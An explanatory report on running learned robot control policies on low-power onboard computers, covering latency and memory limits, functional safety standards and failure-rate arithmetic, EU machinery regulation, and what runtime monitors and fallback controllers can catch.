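# Safety and reliability of learned models on low-power robot hardware, and what runtime monitors can detect

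## Robots that run learned models on board

Many robots now use neural networks to interpret camera images and choose movements, and more and more of these networks run on a computer inside the robot instead of in a data centre. This computer, called edge hardware, may be a chip that draws a few milliwatts or a module that draws 130 watts. A neural network that turns observations into actions is called a learned policy. It is trained on recorded demonstrations, simulated practice, or both, rather than programmed with hand-written rules.

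Most robots at work today are older, single-purpose types. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million industrial robots in use, mostly machines that repeatedly do one job, such as painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Humanoids are still few, though the paper cites a projection that shipments will rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to around 82,000 in 2026. A painting robot repeats a motion that an engineer has checked, but a humanoid in a kitchen has to work out its motion on the spot because it meets objects and people that no engineer described in advance.

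### From one camera image to the next

Robot control is a loop in which sensors measure the scene, a computer calculates a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed scene. The American company Figure has published the rates at which its humanoid runs this loop, so a single observation is easy to trace from sensors to motors.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot whose observation consists of images from cameras in the head and palms, force readings from the fingertips, and the position of every joint. Robot cameras commonly deliver 30 or 60 images a second, or one every 33 or 17 milliseconds. In the perception step, the computer extracts from the pixels whatever matters for the task. Older designs produce an explicit list of objects and positions, while in Helix 02 perception happens in the early layers of the policy itself. The policy, which Figure calls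 System 1, then outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. A much smaller network of 10 million parameters, System 0, converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. After the hand moves, the next image shows its new position.

A slower network above these two interprets the scene and the spoken or written instruction, and passes a summary down. In the company's earlier system, described in Figure's *Helix*, this network ran 7 to 9 times a second on one low-power graphics processor (GPU) while the fast policy ran on another. The fast policy therefore completed 22 to 29 cycles on each summary. Figure built the same lag into the training data so that the policy learned to work with slightly outdated summaries. Even when working correctly, the robot acts on joint positions a few milliseconds old, a picture tens of milliseconds old, and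 an interpretation of the task more than a tenth of a second old.

Control rates vary between robots. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, write that memory delays start to make motors jitter in the working range of 50 to 100 cycles a second. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, describes the same layering for humanoids in general, with the tightest time limits on motor control and the loosest on high-level reasoning. Every stage has a deadline, the latest time at which its output is still useful to the control loop.

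### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

Helix is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed each step of a call for 18 openly available VLA models on two edge computers. A call begins with ordinary processor work, such as preparing the images. A vision encoder then turns the images into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the instruction and the robot's joint state. The last step generates the actions, which models do in different ways. Some produce actions piece by piece, as a chatbot produces text. Others start from random numbers and refine them into a complete movement over a few rounds, and still others produce the whole movement in one pass. A few generate a written chain of reasoning before any action.

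A call to the model usually returns an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot executes before or while the next call runs. The models that Xu and colleagues tested generate 5 to 50 actions per call. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks whose controller executes one action every 50 milliseconds, so a chunk lasts from 0.25 to 2.5 seconds.

Long chunks give slow models more time to run, since a call can take from under a tenth of a second to more than six seconds on the same computer, but they also make the robot act on an old image for longer. If somebody moves a cup just after the camera captures it, a robot that executes all 50 actions before calling the model again will keep reaching for the old position for more than two seconds. Fast motor control does not solve this problem. System 0 in Helix 02, for instance, receives joint positions and body motion but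 no images, so it can correct a stumble but not a reach towards the wrong spot.

### Three classes of onboard computer

The computers that do this work fall roughly into three classes.

| Class | Power | Memory | Typical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | milliwatts to under a watt | kilobytes to a few megabytes | drones of a few tens of grams |
| Mid-range modules, such as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin series | roughly 10 to 60 W | 8 to 64 GB | larger drones, mobile robots, some humanoids |
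| Newest modules, such as NVIDIA's Jetson T4000 and T5000 | 40 to 130 W | 64 to 128 GB | humanoids, advanced industrial robots |

A microcontroller is a single chip that contains a processor and memory. Its memory can hold a small neural network that steers a robot around obstacles, but it is too small for a language model.

The limits are less obvious in the middle class of hardware. The Jetson Orin NX, which NVIDIA recommends for drones and handheld devices, draws 10 to 25 watts and has up to 16 GB of memory. OpenVLA, a VLA model, has about 7 billion parameters, which need about 14 GB at two bytes each. Grover and colleagues point out that this approaches or exceeds the memory left on such a module after accounting for the operating system and camera buffers.

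Memory bandwidth limits these models as well as memory capacity. A model that generates its output piece by piece has to read nearly all its parameters from memory for every piece, so it can run only as fast as the memory supplies them. The Jetson AGX Thor, the developer kit built around the T5000, moves 273 GB a second. At that rate, reading 14 GB of parameters once takes about 51 milliseconds, roughly one control cycle in LIBERO, and a single action may need several passes. The cheaper Jetson Orin Nano Super has a bandwidth of 102 GB a second by NVIDIA's figures and would need about 137 milliseconds per pass. A data-centre processor that moves two terabytes a second would need 7 milliseconds. On a robot, cameras and other sensors also use the same memory channels as the model. Makers often advertise these modules by arithmetic operations per second, but bandwidth is a better guide to how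 fast this sort of model will run.

Electrical power is scarce too. NVIDIA's reference humanoid for researchers, a Unitree H2 Plus with a Thor computer, has a 0.972 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about three hours, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026). The whole robot therefore draws about 324 watts on average. The computer would use 40 per cent of that at its full 130 watts, and about 12 per cent at its minimum of 40 watts.

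Cost is another reason to use smaller modules. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced the T3000, which has the same memory bandwidth as the T5000, a quarter of its memory and about half its power, and is due to go on sale in early 2027. The company also reported that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots had trimmed their software enough to move from a 64 GB Orin module to the 32 GB version. Smaller modules leave less room for software that the task doesn't strictly require, including safety checks.

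### Why the computing happens on the robot

Xu and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on a data centre to get around these limits. First, the scene changes while the data travel, so the answer may be out of date. A hand moving at one metre per second covers ten centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second. Second, wireless connections weaken and drop. Third, a robot in a home or a hospital films people, whose images may not be allowed to leave the building.

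These reasons are strong for fast control and weaker for slow planning. A robot that loses its connection can wait if it is working out which cupboard to open, but not if it is in mid-stride. Designers therefore often split the work, and Grover and colleagues describe systems that keep a large model on a server and a compressed one on the device for urgent tasks. Other systems run entirely on the device, such as Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs a VLA model for two-armed manipulation without a network. This avoids network problems but makes everything depend on one small computer that has to work inside a hot, vibrating machine.

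### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether hidden inside the system or visible to its users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

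A particle of radiation can flip one bit in the memory that stores a policy's parameters. The flipped bit is a fault, and it stays dormant until a calculation uses that parameter. The calculation then produces a wrong intermediate value, which is an error. The error may well have no further effect, because thousands of correct values outweigh the wrong one; Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the system's output. But if the wrong value is large enough, the policy outputs a joint target that is far off, which is a failure.

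The arm has not hit anything yet. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes the sequence as a chain in which the failure of one part is a fault for the next. The motor controller receives the bad target and tracks it accurately, the arm strikes a shelf, and the robot as a whole has failed. Each step takes some time, and a check at any step could stop the sequence.

Learned models fit this scheme, but their specifications are incomplete. Avižienis and colleagues say a system can fail either because its service does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A learned policy's specification is always thin, since nobody can define "pick up the cup" in terms of pixels. A policy that closes the gripper on a person's fingers may have executed every instruction correctly on working hardware. The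 fault then lies in development, perhaps in training images that never showed a hand next to a cup. A memory check that detects flipped bits will not detect this kind of fault.

### Safe is not the same as reliable

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A robot can have either one without the other. A delivery cart that brakes at every shadow and never moves again is safe, but it is unreliable because it delivers nothing. A care robot that completes 99 of 100 tasks is fairly reliable by the standards of current learned policies, but it is unsafe if its one failure is to pour hot coffee over a patient.

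Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a robot moves often. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. A low error rate can also make long tasks unreliable. In Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 successive actions. If each action succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others and with no chance to recover, the whole run would succeed only 54 per cent of the time. To complete 99 runs in 100, each action would have to succeed about 99.98 per cent of the time. Figure says that the robot recovers from some of its mistakes, which would ease the requirement, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and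 that the company gave no error rates and no count of the attempts behind the footage.

That last detail matters for safety because a dropped plastic bowl and a crushed finger each count as one failure in a success rate. Better training can raise the rate without eliminating rare, dangerous mistakes, so engineers look for protection outside the policy. NVIDIA's reference humanoid has an emergency stop on its remote control, which works only if somebody is watching and reacts quickly enough. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time a policy like Figure's issues 50 more sets of joint targets.

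The usual proposal is to automate both halves of that person's job with a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. A runtime monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition is violated or a score passes a threshold. A fallback controller is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when the learned one should not be trusted. Together they are meant to keep a robot safe even though its policy is unreliable. Whether they do depends on which failures of learned inference the robot can detect in time and what it can then do.

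## How reliable a robot's safety functions must be

A runtime monitor and a fallback controller protect people only if they work when needed. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective control systems, has a standard way to specify how often they may fail. Engineers list the robot's safety functions, which are actions that reduce a particular risk, such as cutting the power when somebody presses the emergency stop. They then set a target for each function rather than one for the whole robot. For example, the owner of a kitchen robot can decide how many dropped cups to tolerate, but the function that keeps the robot's arm away from people must meet a numerical reliability target.

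### Dangerous failures per hour

The number includes only dangerous failures, those that leave a safety function unable to act. For example, the contacts in an emergency stop button can weld together so that pressing it does nothing, and nobody may notice until an accident. A broken wire in the emergency stop that halts the robot is only a nuisance, so it isn't included. ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety controls of machinery, sorts safety functions by their average rate of dangerous failure into performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously or that people need more than once a year, the two scales correspond as follows.

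| Dangerous failures must be rarer than one in | The same in years of non-stop running | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 1.1 | PL a | no equivalent |
| 100,000 hours | 11 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 333,000 hours | 38 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 1 million hours | 114 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10 million hours | 1,140 | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 100 million hours | 11,400 | no equivalent | SIL 4 |

The required reliability of a safety function depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 made performance level d (PL d) the default.

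Good parts alone rarely reach these rates, so designers add checks. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that these checks detect. ISO 13849 classes coverage below 60 per cent as none, 60 to 90 per cent as low, 90 to 99 per cent as medium, and 99 per cent or more as high. A part that fails dangerously at a rate λ has undetected dangerous failures at a rate of (1 − DC) × λ. With 99 per cent coverage, a part that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours does so undetected once in 10 million hours.

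Designers also duplicate parts. Under ISO 13849, a Category 3 system must keep its safety function after any single fault, and a Category 4 system must also keep it when undetected faults build up. Common-cause failures, in which one cause such as overheating disables both a part and its backup, limit how much duplication helps. If a tenth of a part's dangerous failures also disable its backup, adding the backup can reduce the rate of dangerous failures by at most a factor of ten.

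Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give a worked example from their employer, Siemens. It is an emergency stop with three stages, and the rates of the stages add up:

- Detection, by the stop button, fails dangerously 0.9 times per billion hours.
- Evaluation, by a safety-rated industrial controller and its input and output modules, fails 5.0 times.
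- Reaction, by two heavy relays that cut the motor power, fails 1.45 times.

The total of 7.35 failures per billion hours, or one in 136 million hours, is comfortably within PL e. This figure is calculated rather than measured in operation. For the relays, engineers start from the number of switching cycles that such parts survive, the share of their failures that are dangerous, and the planned years of use. The result also depends on the calculation method. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives 12.4 failures per billion hours for the same design, mainly because its estimated failure rate for the relays is five times as high. A balancing humanoid cannot use those relays because it falls over when it loses power. ISO plans a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

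### Working parts that are not good enough

These calculations deal with parts that break, but a robot can also hurt someone when all its hardware works, for instance because its person-detection network is not good enough for a cluttered scene. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), for hazards caused by a function's limits or by foreseeable misuse.

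Most failures of learned models are of this sort. Good VLA models complete roughly 93 to 98 per cent of the simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. Parts don't break in the simulation, and hardware errors in the computer running it are too rare to matter, so practically all of the remaining 2 to 7 per cent are failures of a model that ran correctly. Checks for broken parts would catch none of these failures, even with a diagnostic coverage of 99 per cent.

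The standards treat ordinary software differently from relays, but their approach to software is also hard to apply to learned models. IEC 61508 gives no failure rate for a programming mistake, because the same mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input occurs. Instead, it requires more rigorous development methods at higher safety integrity levels, such as reviews, structured design and tests traced back to written requirements. These methods rely on people who can read both the program and its specification. A policy with seven billion parameters contains little that a reviewer can interpret, and its specification has little detail.

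### Three million hours without a failure

A developer could instead treat the learned model as a black box and measure how often it fails. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). After T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on λ is the rate at which this probability equals 5 per cent. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

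PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing that a safety function meets it takes about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, while a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. PL e takes ten times as long, and the Siemens emergency stop would need about 408 million hours. A single dangerous failure during the PL d test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

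The fleet figure looks achievable, but the test has to resemble later use, including how often people step in front of the robot, and somebody has to notice every dangerous failure. The software also has to stay the same. A company that retrains its policy every month cannot simply add up hours from different versions, because the new policy may fail where the old one did not. If the test robots work among people, those people bear the risk during the test.

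Benchmark success rates fall far short of this kind of evidence. If a task takes 30 seconds, a robot attempts 120 an hour, so a success rate of 98 per cent means 2.4 failed tasks an hour and 93 per cent means 8.4. But 2.4 can't be compared directly with one in a million, because a success rate does not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. Even a successful task can be dangerous, since a robot may hit someone's head with its elbow and still put the cup on the shelf. The benchmark also scores the whole policy, whereas a performance level applies only to the function that protects people.

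Even with a 98 per cent success rate, a robot whose policy had no separate protection would meet the PL d rate only if at most one in 2.4 million of the policy's failures were dangerous. A benchmark cannot test this because it covers too few hours. A run of 2,000 tasks lasting 30 seconds each takes under 17 hours, and even if it produced no dangerous events, the 95 per cent upper bound would be about 0.18 dangerous failures an hour. LIBERO also includes no people, so it cannot measure how often a robot would hit someone.

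### The case against relying on tests

Two 1993 papers turned this arithmetic into a general argument. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with aircraft controls in mind, for which a common target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing for that rate directly on one machine would take hundreds of thousands of years. One shortcut they examined is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improving trend, but this still takes too much testing to reach such low rates.

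The other shortcut is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Modest tests of each program can then establish a very low combined failure rate, but only if the programs fail independently. In that case, two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would both fail on only one in 100 million. Checking for independence requires measuring how often both fail together, which takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately for one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two neural networks trained on similar images may well also fail on the same inputs.

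Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that a reasonable person who starts with no real opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for T hours without a failure, should give it a probability of T/(T + S) of surviving another S hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only one half.

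There are three main replies. One is simulation, which accumulates test hours quickly. Running 1,000 copies of a simulator at 100 times real speed produces three million hours in 30 hours. Developers can also concentrate on difficult scenes and correct for how rarely they occur. Simulation is very good at finding failures, but it is weaker as proof of their absence, because the result depends on the quality of the simulated scenes and the estimated frequencies. If the developers never thought to include a child crawling under a table, for example, no number of simulated hours without a failure will show how the robot responds to one.

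A second reply is that a developer may already have evidence of reliability before testing, such as records from earlier products, an analysis of the design, or a formal proof. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, prior evidence counts as extra failure-free hours. If it is worth 2.9 million hours, 100,000 hours of testing complete the case for PL d. Almost all of the confidence then comes from the prior evidence, so someone has to justify the 2.9 million hours, which was Littlewood and Strigini's objection. For a new learned policy in a new kind of kitchen, it is hard to see where that much prior evidence could come from.

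The most convincing reply is to keep the part that needs the low failure rate small. The robot can have an unreliable policy if a simple, separate function stops it in time. Engineers can inspect or formally verify a few hundred lines of code that compare a distance with a limit, and they can add up the known failure rates of the hardware, as with the emergency stop. This is consistent with the 1993 papers, which criticised attempts to prove such low rates statistically. The weakness of this approach is its input, because a proof that the robot stops whenever the measured distance falls below one metre does not cover the measurement itself. Factories often solve this with a light curtain, a row of beams that a person interrupts by walking through, but a robot that moves around a home has nowhere to put one. If it relies on a neural network to find people, that network becomes part of the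 safety function, and the three million hours apply to it. How much the separate function lowers the failure rate of the whole robot also depends on which failures a monitor can recognise.

### Standards and law in late 2026

According to Ding and colleagues, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, and its companion document ISO/TS 15066 define several ways for a robot to work near people. The robot may stop while a person is in its space, be guided by hand, keep a distance that depends on speed, or limit the force of any contact. In their reading, these rules all depend on the robot becoming harmless when it stops or loses power.

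No finished international standard yet sets the requirements a neural network must meet to be part of a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, describes the risks and available methods. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. According to the outline from BSI, the British standards body, the series will cover learned models inside a safety function, conventional safety functions wrapped around a learned system, and AI tools used to design safety functions. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026.

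European law will change sooner, on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, begins to apply. It requires control systems to be built so that faults in their hardware or logic do not lead to hazardous situations, but it sets no permitted failure rate. Manufacturers usually use standards to show that they comply. The regulation adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside a defined task and space, it must be possible to correct the machines at any time, and data on the safety decisions of their software must be kept for a year.

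The strictest procedure applies to safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and to such systems built into a machine. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess these, so the manufacturer cannot certify them alone. This procedure applies when the learned part performs a safety function. A policy that only picks up cups does not meet that condition if something else keeps people safe.

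It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, as most do. The Regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that whether the rule applies depends on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learns. This interpretation does not bind courts or authorities. The answer matters a great deal because a frozen person detector is probably the most likely learned safety component on a robot. If it falls outside the self-evolving category, it may still belong to the Regulation's separate list of protective devices that detect people, which do not always require outside assessment.

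The EU's AI Act was also going to impose its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few articles apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

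KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, describes the change as a late and long-disputed amendment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from KAN's French counterpart, notes that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, but the effect depends on what the European Commission writes. Robot makers will therefore probably work under the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements for its first year and a half, without the detailed AI rules that are to follow.

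### A safety design on two 6-TOPS boards

Some developers are trying to fit a learned safety function onto cheap edge hardware. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype from two Rockchip RK3588 boards, each with a neural-network accelerator that performs up to 6 trillion operations a second (6 TOPS). The prototype is intended to meet Category 3 and PL d, the combination that robot makers know from the 2011 standard. The paper does not claim certification, although its title calls the architecture "ISO-Compliant".

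Each board independently processes camera images to detect people and estimate how far away they are. It compares this distance with a limit, which is the highest closing speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus one and a half times the robot's braking distance. The robot stops if a person is within the limit, slows down if they are a little beyond it, and otherwise runs at full speed. During design, a large language model helped turn the text of ISO 13849 into this rule, subject to checks by engineers, but the model is not used while the robot runs. The boards exchange regular signals and measure each other's supply voltages so that one can carry on if the other fails. If a calculation takes too long, the board triggers an emergency stop.

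Huang and colleagues tested the timing over 10,000 cycles in three scenes: a single worker in clear view, a partly hidden worker, and several workers. The average time from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 57.66 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 9 centimetres in the longest of these times, so the delay adds little to the safe distance. But 10,000 cycles, run one after another, last only about six minutes. No cycle took longer than 57.66 milliseconds, so by the same arithmetic as before, the chance of a slower one is at most 3 in 10,000. At this speed, that would still allow about 30 slower cycles an hour.

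They also injected four faults. The system detected a frozen accelerator in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a missing signal from the other board in 52. It took two seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in two seconds, so safety then depends on the other board having a working view of the same area. Restarting a board after a serious fault took about 40 seconds, during which the robot has only one channel. Diagnostic coverage is the share of all dangerous failures that a system detects, weighted by how often each occurs, so four successful detections are not enough to establish it.

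The team also tested recognition of suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour, using a workstation instead of the boards. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour. One set of object tests scored 0.45.

The tests therefore give some support to the design's handling of broken hardware. The paper reports no rate of missed people, although its safety function depends on finding them. A second board may not reduce that rate much. The two halves of the design are symmetric, and if both run the same trained detector on similar views, when one board misses a person, the other probably will too.

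## When a correct output arrives too late

A person detector or a policy can produce a correct output and still cause an accident, because the scene changes during the computation. Latency is the time from an observation to the output that uses it, and throughput is the number of outputs per second. Jitter is the variation in latency from one call to the next, and it can make a system with good average latency miss its deadlines.

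Throughput is one divided by latency if a robot waits for each call to finish before starting the next, but not if calls overlap. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates throughput for a robot that sends its images over a 4G connection to a distant data centre, where each answer takes 273 milliseconds. The robot gets 3.7 answers a second if it waits for each one and 50.5 if it keeps sending images without waiting, but every answer is still based on an image that is 273 milliseconds old.

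Action chunks have a similar effect because one call supplies many actions. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a call to the VLA model π0.5 takes 405 milliseconds and returns 50 actions, or one per 8.1 milliseconds of computing. VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, takes 93 milliseconds and returns 8 actions, or one per 11.6 milliseconds. π0.5 therefore produces more actions per second, although it takes more than four times as long to respond to an image.

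### Eighteen models on two edge computers

These timings come from VLA-HWBench, which covers 18 models on the Thor and on an AMD computer, the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. One model can generate actions in two ways, so there are 19 configurations. Without optional speed-ups, a call took between 77 milliseconds (X-VLA) and 6.3 seconds (VLA-0) on the Thor, and between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. LIBERO's controller executes 20 actions a second, so Xu and colleagues counted a configuration as fast enough if its latency divided by the number of actions per call was under 50 milliseconds. Ten of the 19 configurations were fast enough on the Thor and nine on the AMD computer.

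This test is lenient because it measures throughput rather than reaction time and counts every action in a chunk, even if the robot discards some of them. In its developers' evaluation, VLA-0 executes only one of the eight actions from each call. On the Thor, that means one action every 6.3 seconds rather than every 0.8 seconds. VLA-0's reported results on LIBERO are still strong because the simulated scene normally stands still until the next action arrives, so a slow model isn't penalized. In a real kitchen, the scene can change while the model is computing.

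To find out where the time goes, the team timed seven stages of each call. Four are the main steps, from preparing the images on the ordinary processor (CPU) to generating the actions. The other three are copying the data to the GPU, converting the result into robot commands, and the software's remaining work between stages. Action generation was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Thor. It takes roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot run the rounds in parallel.

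π0.5 refines random numbers into a chunk of actions over N rounds, and its latency on the Thor fits 259 + 14.7N milliseconds, or 406 milliseconds for ten rounds. VLA-0 writes its actions as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens, and each token needs a pass of about 30 milliseconds through the language model. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is 53 times as fast as VLA-0, though it has nearly as many parameters (3.1 billion against 3.8 billion). Written reasoning also adds latency. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds per call with reasoning and 142 milliseconds without it, but the team did not test whether it still completes its tasks without reasoning.

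Across the whole collection, parameter count explained only 9 per cent of the variance in latency on the Thor and 15 per cent on the AMD computer, both on logarithmic scales. In such a mixed collection, differences in how the models generate actions outweigh the effect of size. Size still matters within a single design. Jiang and colleagues estimate that enlarging π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 2.7 to 9.1 billion parameters would cut its speed on the Thor from 19 to 3.9 calls a second.

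### Calculated and measured speeds

The figure of 19 calls a second for π0 was calculated with a tool called VLA-Perf rather than measured. For each operation, VLA-Perf calculates how long the arithmetic would take at the chip's peak speed and how long moving the data would take at its peak memory bandwidth. It then adds up the longer of the two times for every operation. For π0 with three cameras on the Thor, the total is 52.6 milliseconds. Real software is slower because it never reaches peak speed throughout. The developers checked the method on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, where a carefully tuned program took 20 to 37 milliseconds and the calculation gave 15 to 30.

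The gap is much larger on the Thor, where π0.5 with its standard software took nearly eight times as long as the estimate for π0. Tuned software, which also converted the model's 32-bit parts to 16-bit numbers, cut the time to 73 milliseconds, although with a lighter load of two images and ten actions. Using 4-bit and 8-bit numbers reduced it further, to 44 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that the standard software, including its use of 32-bit numbers, accounts for most of the gap. Tuned software with 4-bit numbers existed for only two of the 18 models.

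VLA-Perf also assumes that the Thor performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion. The discrepancy should make little difference, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of every part of π0 in the calculation.

Published latencies can differ even for the same model on the same computer. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites 150.9 milliseconds for GR00T N1.7 on the Thor. The VLA-HWBench team measured 119 milliseconds with standard software and 46 with tuned software. A latency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the software, number format and camera set-up used.

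### How far a person walks before the robot reacts

A robot that executes all 50 actions in a chunk at 20 actions per second goes 2.5 seconds without using a new image. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres.

The latency of the call adds to this. Suppose π0.5 computes the next chunk while the current one runs, so that the arm never pauses. The last action of a chunk then ends 2.9 seconds after the camera took the image used to compute it. Somebody who steps into view just after that image is taken can walk 4.6 metres before the robot starts to respond.

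The robot could instead take a new image as soon as each call finishes, and switch to the new chunk as soon as it is ready. Its actions are then based on an image no older than twice the latency, because the robot keeps using one result while it computes the next. For π0.5 this is 0.81 seconds, or 1.3 metres of walking. The same calculation gives the following distances for four models on the Thor.

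| Model | Time per call | Actions per call | Distance walked if the robot executes whole chunks | Distance walked if it re-plans after every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 ms | 30 | 2.5 m | 0.25 m |
| VLA-Adapter | 93 ms | 8 | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| π0.5 | 405 ms | 50 | 4.6 m | 1.3 m |
| VLA-0 | 6.3 s | 8 | 20 m | 20 m |

These distances use median latencies and leave out camera and motor delays and the robot's braking distance. VLA-0 gains nothing from re-planning because its calls already run back to back.

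Re-planning after every call keeps the GPU running constantly, so it draws more power and produces more heat. Each new chunk also arrives late. When π0.5 returns one, the times for its first eight actions have already passed, and the remaining actions may not continue the current movement smoothly. Real-time chunking and designs with separate fast and slow controllers are attempts to solve this.

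Lee and colleagues vary how much of each chunk the robot executes. In a single call, their method generates several chunks from different random numbers, and a paired chunk for each from slightly altered numbers. It discards the chunks that differ most from their pairs at the start. For each remaining chunk, it finds the point where this difference rises above its early average. The robot executes the chunk in which this point comes latest, up to that point. This reduced the number of calls by 25 to 60 per cent and raised success rates compared with executing a fixed number of actions. However, all the chunks come from the same image, so comparing them cannot detect a person who has walked up since the image was taken.

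A fast policy can also become slow on a small computer. In *CT-VAM*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a policy with only 68 million parameters on a desktop graphics card and on a Jetson Orin NX. Each call to the policy took about 56 milliseconds on the desktop card and 200 to 256 milliseconds on the Jetson. The robot had to pour balls from a bottle into a bowl. When it waited for each call, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with the desktop card and 17 of 20 with the Jetson. When it computed while moving, it succeeded in 19 and 18. Differences this small could be due to chance, and pouring balls does not test how quickly a robot reacts to people.

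### Why timing varies on small computers

A model can have an acceptable average latency and still be too slow on some calls. On the Thor, the model OpenVLA-OFT had a median latency of 250 milliseconds, but one call in 20 took 360 milliseconds or more. If the deadline were 300 milliseconds, the median call would meet it, but the model would miss it at least once every five seconds or so. On the AMD computer, the model was slower but far steadier, with a median of 495 milliseconds and 95 per cent of calls at or below 498.

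Some of the variation in latency comes from the model. Over 24 images from one simulated task, the latency of MolmoAct2's token-by-token version varied by 122 per cent of its median on the Thor and 121 per cent on the AMD computer, because the number of tokens it generates depends on the scene. VLA-Adapter's latency varied by 25 per cent on the Thor but only 1 per cent on the AMD computer, which suggests that its variation came from the computer rather than the model.

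The CPU is one likely source of such delays. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7 on the Thor, preparing the input on the CPU took 39 per cent of the call, more than any other stage, and a faster GPU would not shorten it. About a third of this preparation time went into waking CPU threads that had gone to sleep while the GPU worked.

Other programs on the robot also compete for the processor. Grover and colleagues report that unpredictable scheduling can cause delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds, which is one to four cycles for a controller that runs 100 times a second. Software that combines data from several sensors can add to the delay because it often has to wait for the slowest one.

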